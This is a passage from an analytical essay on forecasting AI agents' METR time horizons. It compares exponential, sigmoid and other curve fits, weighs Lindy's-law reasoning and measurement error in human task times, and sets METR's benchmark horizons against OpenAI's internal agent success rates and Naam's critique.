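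On a logarithmic scale, this is a parabola that flattens near the top. With three technologies, an initial doubling time of four months would lengthen to six months, then twelve, and then growth would stop.

The theorem is correct but doesn't quite describe the model that Ge and colleagues fitted. In the theorem, every technology contributes its full growth from the beginning, so total growth can only slow down, but METR's horizons began growing faster in 2024. The fitted model allows a speed-up because of the 1 in its bracket. While reasoning ability is small, the bracket stays near 1 and adds almost no growth. It adds more once reasoning ability is larger.

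The plateau also follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies. If a new technology arrives before the last one levels off, growth continues, as it did for decades with successive generations of chips. Ge and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs, and they leave that question to others.

### What the next models did

On December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is above the 200-minute ceiling. Anthropic had released the model five days after the last one that Ge and colleagues included. This measurement alone was weak evidence against the curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5, which includes 200 minutes.

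Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR published its estimate of the model's horizon on February 20, 2026, eleven days after the preprint, and later corrected it to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR measured the horizon on TH1.1, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of the interval.

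A separate series, based on the WeirdML tasks, doesn't show a plateau after June 2025 either. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports horizons of 14.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. That is a doubling every four and a half months, close to the 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) fitted to the whole series since 2023.

The two-sigmoid model held up longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. By November, leading models had horizons of about 40 hours. That was almost four times the 11 hours or so predicted by the old exponential, in which GPT-5's 137-minute horizon doubles every seven months. The two-sigmoid forecast had by then fallen below that exponential.

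This counts strongly against the abstract's claim that "the data does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". It counts less against the aim Ge and colleagues state in the paper, which was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also call continued exponential growth plausible.

Sigmoid fits are the most fragile. *AGI Progress Journal*, a blog, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data from February 2026 and got a ceiling of about 17 days. Even if a day means eight working hours, that is 40 times the ceiling implied by the earlier fit. Some of the difference may come from the change of task suite, but a ceiling that changes this much within weeks can't be used to predict where growth will end.

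### Four shapes that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares possible shapes more carefully. It reanalyses the TH1.1 results with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are tasks. In the statistical model, a task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need, and a random term allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

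The author then fitted four curves for how ability changes over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic curve makes growth faster than exponential, a power law can bend up or down, and a saturating curve levels off. The author compared the curves by estimating how well each would predict a result left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them, and their predicted probabilities were about equally accurate.

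| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon at 50% success | 125-year horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
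| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Brackets show 95% intervals. The central dates differ by up to ten months for the one-month horizon and by up to 31 months for the 125-year horizon, a threshold linked to the AI Futures model's Automated Coder. The one-month dates are later than they would be at the same doubling time if a month meant 167 working hours, as METR defines it, probably because the reanalysis uses calendar months of about 730 hours.

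Each interval assumes that its curve shape is right, so a forecaster who is unsure of the shape needs a range covering several rows. Even that range would be too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

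A METR staff member replied that including earlier AI models, back to GPT-2, should narrow the choice of curve, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the author added the older results, the curves' fit scores became even closer, and the data showed a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no smooth curve followed well. Adding older data doesn't help much in choosing a curve if the underlying process changed during the period.

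The forecast dates also depend on the required success rate. Under exponential growth, the reanalysis predicts an 80% success rate on one-month tasks of average difficulty in February 2029, but not until October 2030 on one-month tasks chosen at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR agreed with using random tasks but got much longer 80% horizons from a similar model. They disagree about how capable AI already is, so resolving the disagreement would shift the forecasts but would not show the shape of the curve.

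Leaving out one result at a time is also a weak test of a forecast, because the fit still includes results from later models. Epoch AI used a stricter test when it looked for an acceleration. It fitted eight curve shapes to the models released up to a certain date, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as separate lines for reasoning and other models, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

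Epoch AI's list of curves was better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. Five of the eight could only accelerate. Two allowed a change of slope and could in principle have shown slower growth, but none had a ceiling or levelled off gradually.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

If the data can't show when a trend will end, a forecaster could instead use how long it has already lasted. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in May 2026. He ranked the sigmoid paper first in a list of failed predictions that a trend would level off, ahead of the forecasts for solar power and the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilize. He accepts that every exponential trend ends but sees no reason to expect that to happen just when somebody analyses it.

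Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what produces a trend. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, a visitor who learns that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago can reasonably expect another eruption soon, but not if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

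To turn the rule into a probability, suppose that an observer meets a trend of age A at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its total life is A/u, so it lasts at least s more years only if u is at most A/(A + s). The chance that it ends sooner is

P(end within s years) = s / (A + s)

This is the Pareto distribution that Alexander assumes. He dates the trend from 2019, so A is seven years, which gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least another seven. Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median, because this distribution has an infinite average.

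The answer changes with the starting date. The table uses the same formula for May 2026.

| Trend dated from | Age | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, the start of deep learning | 14 years | 13% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the faster growth of horizons | 2 years | 50% |
| October 2024, Epoch AI's date for the speed-up | 1.6 years | 56% |

Alexander's wording supports a later start date than 2019, because he measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and horizons began doubling faster in 2024. The figures are compatible because they describe different events. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the fast trend would end but the trend that began in 2019 would continue. A forecaster could consistently give even odds to the fast trend ending and a much lower chance to the 2019 trend ending. The rule also can't be used to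 predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or speeding up.

The rule's weakest assumption is that forecasters know only the trend's age. They also know quite a lot about AI companies' budgets and the growth of compute, and Alexander says that such knowledge should take precedence. He is also unsure what a Pareto distribution means in this case. His argument works best against someone who predicts an imminent plateau without saying what will cause it, since that person is claiming to know more than the trend's age.

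### A forecast between two slopes

Cotra faced this choice of starting date in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra later worked out what each possible trend would have implied for the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025 | 16 hours |
| 6 months | A rule of thumb, two doublings a year | 20 hours |
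| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

Cotra raised the rule of thumb's 20 hours to 24 because growth might have sped up. On a logarithmic scale, that is only a quarter of the way from 20 to 43. The 24-hour figure implies a doubling time of 5.3 months, which matches neither the long-run trend nor the recent one. Cotra also counted from the start of January instead of Opus 4.5's release in November, which left out a month of growth.

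By early March the forecast already looked too low. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. Cotra wrote that after ten more months of progress, agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

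Cotra's second forecast may turn out too high. The 40 hours reported in November is well above the January median and close to what the 118-day doubling time implies. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 52 hours by the end of December. The new suite makes the comparison rough, but Cotra seems to have overcorrected for a single very uncertain measurement.

A forecast that averages two growth rates will be wrong whichever rate is right. Someone who thought the old and new rates equally likely should have expected either about 16 to 20 hours or about 43 to 54 hours, with values in between less likely. Their 80th percentile would then have been well above Cotra's 40 hours, as Cotra acknowledges. Cotra now thinks that extending only the previous year's growth would have worked better. It would have in this case, but the same method applied in 2011 would have predicted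 a $24 genome for 2015.

### How many models it takes to see a break

The number of new models needed to confirm a change depends on how large it is compared with the measurement error. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months and the growth rate changes by δ a month. After t months, the logarithm of the horizon is δt away from the old line. If n models appear at times t₁ to tₙ after the change, and each measured logarithm has an independent error with standard deviation s, the estimate of δ has a standard error of

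s / √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the change once δ is 2.8 times this standard error. If the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, s is 0.35. METR recorded six new highest horizons in 2025, so a new record every two months is a reasonable assumption.

If the doubling time lengthened from four months to seven, the growth rate would fall from 0.173 to 0.099 a month. Five models, at two, four, six, eight and ten months, would give a standard error of 0.024. The fall of 0.074 is 3.1 times that, which is enough to detect the slowdown, but four models would be too few. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with an error as large as the one for Opus 4.6.

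| Change from doubling every 4 months | Models needed, error of a factor of two | Models needed, error as for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops | 3 (6 months) | 4 (8 months) |
| Slows to every 7 months | 5 (10 months) | 8 (16 months) |
| Slows to every 5 months | 8 (16 months) | 13 (26 months) |
| Speeds up to every 3 months | 6 (12 months) | 9 (18 months) |

These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if forecasters know the old trend line exactly and know when the change happened. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, so a slowdown to five months (152 days) would fall within the uncertainty about the old rate. The numbers are pessimistic in another way, because some measurement errors affect all models alike and cancel out when forecasters compare them.

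A single model's result can be enough to reject a specific curve if the curve's prediction is far off. In August 2025, METR reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in AI 2027, a well-known scenario for rapid AI progress, which predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about that curve, since Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 42 minutes at the end of the year. But growth was still speeding up, which a single model's result could not show.

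One unusually good model doesn't establish a faster trend. It could be a single jump, after which later models stay a constant distance above the old trend line, or the start of a faster rate, in which case they keep moving further above it. Telling these apart takes several later models, which is why a jump at Claude Mythos could explain Anthropic's public results almost as well as a lasting acceleration.

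The tasks also have to be hard enough for the newest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its TH1.1 task suite. If horizons seemed to level off above that length, the reason might only be that the suite had too few hard tasks. Switching to a new suite can hide a change in the growth rate or create a false one, unless METR tests enough old models on the new tasks to recalculate the earlier rate.

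Longer tasks can distort the slope as well. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the error bars on horizons by 14% but barely changes the doubling time. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested. Those times would be too short, which would understate the newest models' horizons and make growth look slower than it was.

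Cotra describes a distortion in the opposite direction. People can usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces, so an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might also manage far longer projects by splitting them up. Horizons could then rise sharply even if the underlying ability were improving no faster than before. One of Cotra's METR colleagues suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need, because adding people shortens a project only if they can divide the work.

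Changes in the inputs gave Moore early warning of a slowdown in 1975, and in AI they may show a change before the time horizons do. Signs of a slowdown would be slower growth in compute budgets or reinforcement learning that already uses most of the available compute, but outsiders see little of either.

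## How far the measured horizon carries over to longer and real work

Time horizons could also keep doubling on schedule while their meaning changes, as happened with transistor counts. People read the number of transistors per chip as a measure of miniaturization, but it rose partly because chips grew larger. A 40-hour horizon describes an agent's results on one set of tasks, each labelled with how long it takes a human. Whether that agent can do a week of somebody's job depends on how accurate the labels are and how closely the tasks resemble the job.

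### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

To find where an agent's success curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, and only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more. If an agent succeeds on most of these long tasks, METR has few failures to fit, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For this reason, METR warned in May 2026 about measurements above 16 hours.

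METR's March 2026 correction to its regression had already exposed this weakness. It lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. The larger cuts to recent models also made the trend less steep.

The human times are least reliable for the same long tasks. METR measured times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen count 29% of tasks, or about 66, that have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. If those 66 include the 26 long tasks without measured times, then METR estimated only about 20% of the other tasks, compared with 84% of the long ones.

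Measuring more long tasks would be expensive. METR typically has people attempt each task about four times, so a single 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and some of those attempts would fail. TH2's longer tasks raise the upper limit of what can be measured, but the new limit probably depends even more on estimates.

Suppose METR's estimates of how long people take on the long tasks were all double the true times. Correcting them would cut the newest models' horizons by nearly half but hardly change those of models that can only do tasks of a few minutes. This would remove almost one doubling from the recent end of the trend.

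### Why the growth rate is sturdier than the hours

In ErnestScribbler's check of the human times, the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves moved much more.

One reason is that METR leaves failed attempts out when it estimates a task's length, although the people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and two others give up after four. The geometric mean of the successes is 1.4 hours. If the other two would have needed at least four hours each, the geometric mean for all four is at least 2.4 hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

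People also differ a lot in speed. If everyone METR timed was faster or slower than average by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours might then have a true value of 17 or 92 hours. At 131 days per doubling, an error that size would move the date of any milestone by about five months in either direction.

All models share these errors, so the slope hardly changes. It could change more if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings. If the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the one-minute tasks, an average person would need 16 hours for the longer tasks, and the range would span 9.9 doublings. A doubling time of 131 days would then shorten to 118 days,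 which is a bigger change than ErnestScribbler could produce in any other way.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

Even perfectly measured hours might be a poor scale for AI ability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, α the ability of a particular AI, and f a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with the same β for every model. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, f may rise steeply, rise slowly or stay level, but never fall. All the AI systems share it, so their results combine to determine its shape.

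In a second version, task difficulties are scattered around the curve, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate from it in the same direction. This version also allows for one AI's repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. An AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three fits are nearly identical for the strongest systems.

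The reason is the nearly flat stretch of the curve between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time on most of the scale, but by only a tenth of a unit inside that stretch. Going from 3 minutes to 30 then takes 0.33 units of improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes 3.3. If AI gains one unit every four months, the first tenfold increase takes about six weeks and the second 13 months.

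Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's plot shows no such leap because METR's method forces a straight line through each model's results on all the tasks, while the flat stretch covers only some of them. The resulting horizons therefore follow a model's overall ability more closely than they follow the length of task it can do. Nguyen and Fithian's own ability scores, once rescaled, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

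The line seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, so the plot is useful for comparing rates of progress. But around the time of GPT-4, the number of minutes on the axis, taken literally, was a poor guide to which tasks a model could do.

The curve may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the forecasts matter most. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, horizons will jump after a small improvement. If long projects need some ability that short tasks hardly test, such as remembering why an approach failed two weeks earlier, horizons will stall while models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the usual checks, which assume a straight line, would miss either change.

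### Other kinds of work

Software tasks suit this method unusually well because longer ones tend to be harder for AI. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found little relation between human time and AI success. A person has to watch an hour-long video to answer even an easy question about it, so the time is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work, and they suggest that the best scale for robotics might not be human time.

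Even where the method works, horizons can differ widely between types of task. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, than for software and reasoning tasks. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use lags by 21 to 27 months. A forecaster who knows only the software horizon could therefore predict two years too early that agents can do an office job.

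METR also found fairly similar growth in several fields, which many people read as independent support for its trend. A critic writing on the news site Transformer disputes this, arguing that many of the human times on the other benchmarks are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. The benchmarks could therefore share errors. This objection weakens the case that AI is improving equally fast at real work in every field, but it is no reason to think that true growth is slower in one field than in another.

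### Work that a program cannot score

METR scores its tasks automatically, but software that passes a test may still be unfit to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each issue, ran the maintainers' own tests on its code, and then had people review the code as a maintainer would. The agent passed the tests on about 38% of the issues, but none of its work was ready to merge. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

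A stricter standard doesn't necessarily change the growth rate. If reviewers always want work that is, say, eight times harder to produce than work that passes the tests, the horizon for mergeable code is three doublings behind but grows just as fast. It will grow more slowly if models improve faster on work that a program can check, which is likely because reinforcement learning depends on such checks.

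For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks from AI research that depend on judgment and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

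METR did, however, rate recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Apparently, a design can get that rating and still be useless to the people who asked for it.

Nobody can calculate a doubling time from these grades, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" show which model is better but not by how much. The gap between them could be two doublings of the horizon or ten. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the weak results, welcomed the new tests but thought much more work was needed.

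### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Records of actual use avoid the problem of artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the work that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without intervention, up from 23% in March.

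The last two rows of the table give rough horizons, calculated from these percentages with METR's logistic formula, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands.

| Agents at OpenAI, without human intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
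| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, but it was only about an eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed, because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Success rates were below 50% in both bands, so the 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% ones.

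A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

An earlier report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) series, published in September, describes how the company produced such numbers. An AI agent read the records of each session, judged whether the task had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success in those tasks may well be a matter of judgment, in which case the remaining tasks resemble METR's more than ordinary research does.

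The September report also said that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours only because the intern works under human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

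OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Such a change can lower the overall success rate even as agents improve. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of both, for an overall rate of 50%. The agents then improve to 90% and 30%. If this encourages researchers to delegate three unusual tasks for every routine one, the overall rate drops to 45%.

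Changes in delegation can also make agents look better than they are. Researchers who learn what agents do well may stop giving them other tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. However, there is some evidence that people became more ambitious. In May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked it for something that would take a person over an hour, and OpenAI found that users moved to harder and longer tasks as the agent improved. That shift was probably larger between bands than within them, so the rise from 23% to 46% probably reflects a real improvement, though its size is uncertain.

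### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) uses these records to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. Some of these forecasts imply that by 2027 agents will complete tasks that take people years. Naam estimated the horizons of agents inside OpenAI and, from Google's published description of Gemini 4 Argon, inside Google. Both were far shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did, which widened the gap.

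For the other side of the comparison, Naam estimated the 80% horizon METR would find for a model from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than taking the horizon directly from METR's tests. The ratio is this estimate divided by the company's internal horizon.

| Expected 80% horizon taken from | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
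| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index score of the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's published success rates imply a similar horizon, 16 minutes, so Naam's reading of the internal data seems sound.

The 26.7-hour figure looks less secure. For recent models, METR's 50% horizons have been four to seven times as long as its 80% horizons. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would therefore imply a 50% horizon of roughly 107 to 187 hours, but in November, more than two months later, The Information put METR's figure at about one working week, or 40 hours. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 6 to 10 hours, which is 29 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That range includes the ratio of 33 for matching models. Much of the gap between 33 and 133 probably comes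 from the conversion and from comparing one company's agents with another company's model.

One of the three objections Naam addresses is that the capabilities index may be the wrong measure. The forecasters Naam criticizes include some who used the same index to extend METR's trend, and it is fair to use the index against them. The index gives weaker evidence against METR, whose own measurements are lower than the converted scores.

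Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In that case the frontier figure describes Anthropic's models, and short horizons at the other two companies don't contradict it. This objection doesn't apply to the ratios for matching models, because they compare each company's model with itself. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls it irresponsible that the company redacted the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

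The remaining objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in somebody else's system, or to find an effect that does not exist. METR's suite contains few such tasks, since people have completed most of them. If a share q of tasks is impossible and β is 1, the success rate on tasks of length t becomes

p = (1 − q) · h / (h + t)

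where h is the 50% horizon on the tasks that can be done. With 15% impossible tasks, the measured 50% horizon falls to 0.7 h, but the 80% horizon falls from h/4 to h/16. With 20%, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate. A modest number of hopeless requests could thus shrink an 80% horizon fourfold while barely affecting the 50% one.

An 80% success rate is a weak basis for comparison. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten because of how METR handles differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. If so, every ratio in the table would change by the same factor.

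Naam's criticism of the forecasts still applies even though some tasks are impossible, because companies pay for work on the tasks they have, including the vague and hopeless ones. For a forecast that agents will do a researcher's job, the internal success rates are the more relevant evidence, and in October they were far below what a person would achieve. Naam's explanation for the gap between benchmark and internal results is also plausible. Automatically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, as METR has acknowledged.

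### Which comparisons measure the same thing

Two time horizons are comparable only if they are based on the same tasks, the same people's completion times and the same standard of success. In most disputes about real-world horizons, people compare numbers that differ in all three.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on one METR suite | Tasks, human times, scoring | Only the model, until the suite runs out of hard tasks |
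| Horizons from TH1.1 and TH2 | The general method | Tasks and the share of estimated times |
| OpenAI's agents in March and October | The company and the method of judging | The model and possibly the work people delegate |
| METR's horizons and OpenAI's internal ones | The unit, hours of human work | Tasks, human times and scoring |
| Software and computer use | The general method | The field, and usually the source of the human times |

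METR's and OpenAI's human times may be less comparable than they seem. METR timed skilled people who were new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code. On issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A task that METR would label as ten hours might therefore take an insider between half an hour and two hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to an insider, this alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. An AI agent made those estimates from session records, so it is unclear whether they refer to an insider or a newcomer.

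An agent's horizon alone also isn't enough to calculate how much it speeds up research. A researcher working with an agent spends time writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the output. METR notes that measuring that time would take detailed logs or screen recordings. Doubling the agent's horizon could cut that time by less than half if the remaining mistakes are harder to find.

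METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct test. Every participant had the same job, making a script that fine-tunes a model run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed and the models were assigned at random, the difference can't come from people choosing easier work for the better model. But the pilot covers only one task, with a score that a program can measure, so it doesn't show whether the newer model helps as much in deciding what to work on.
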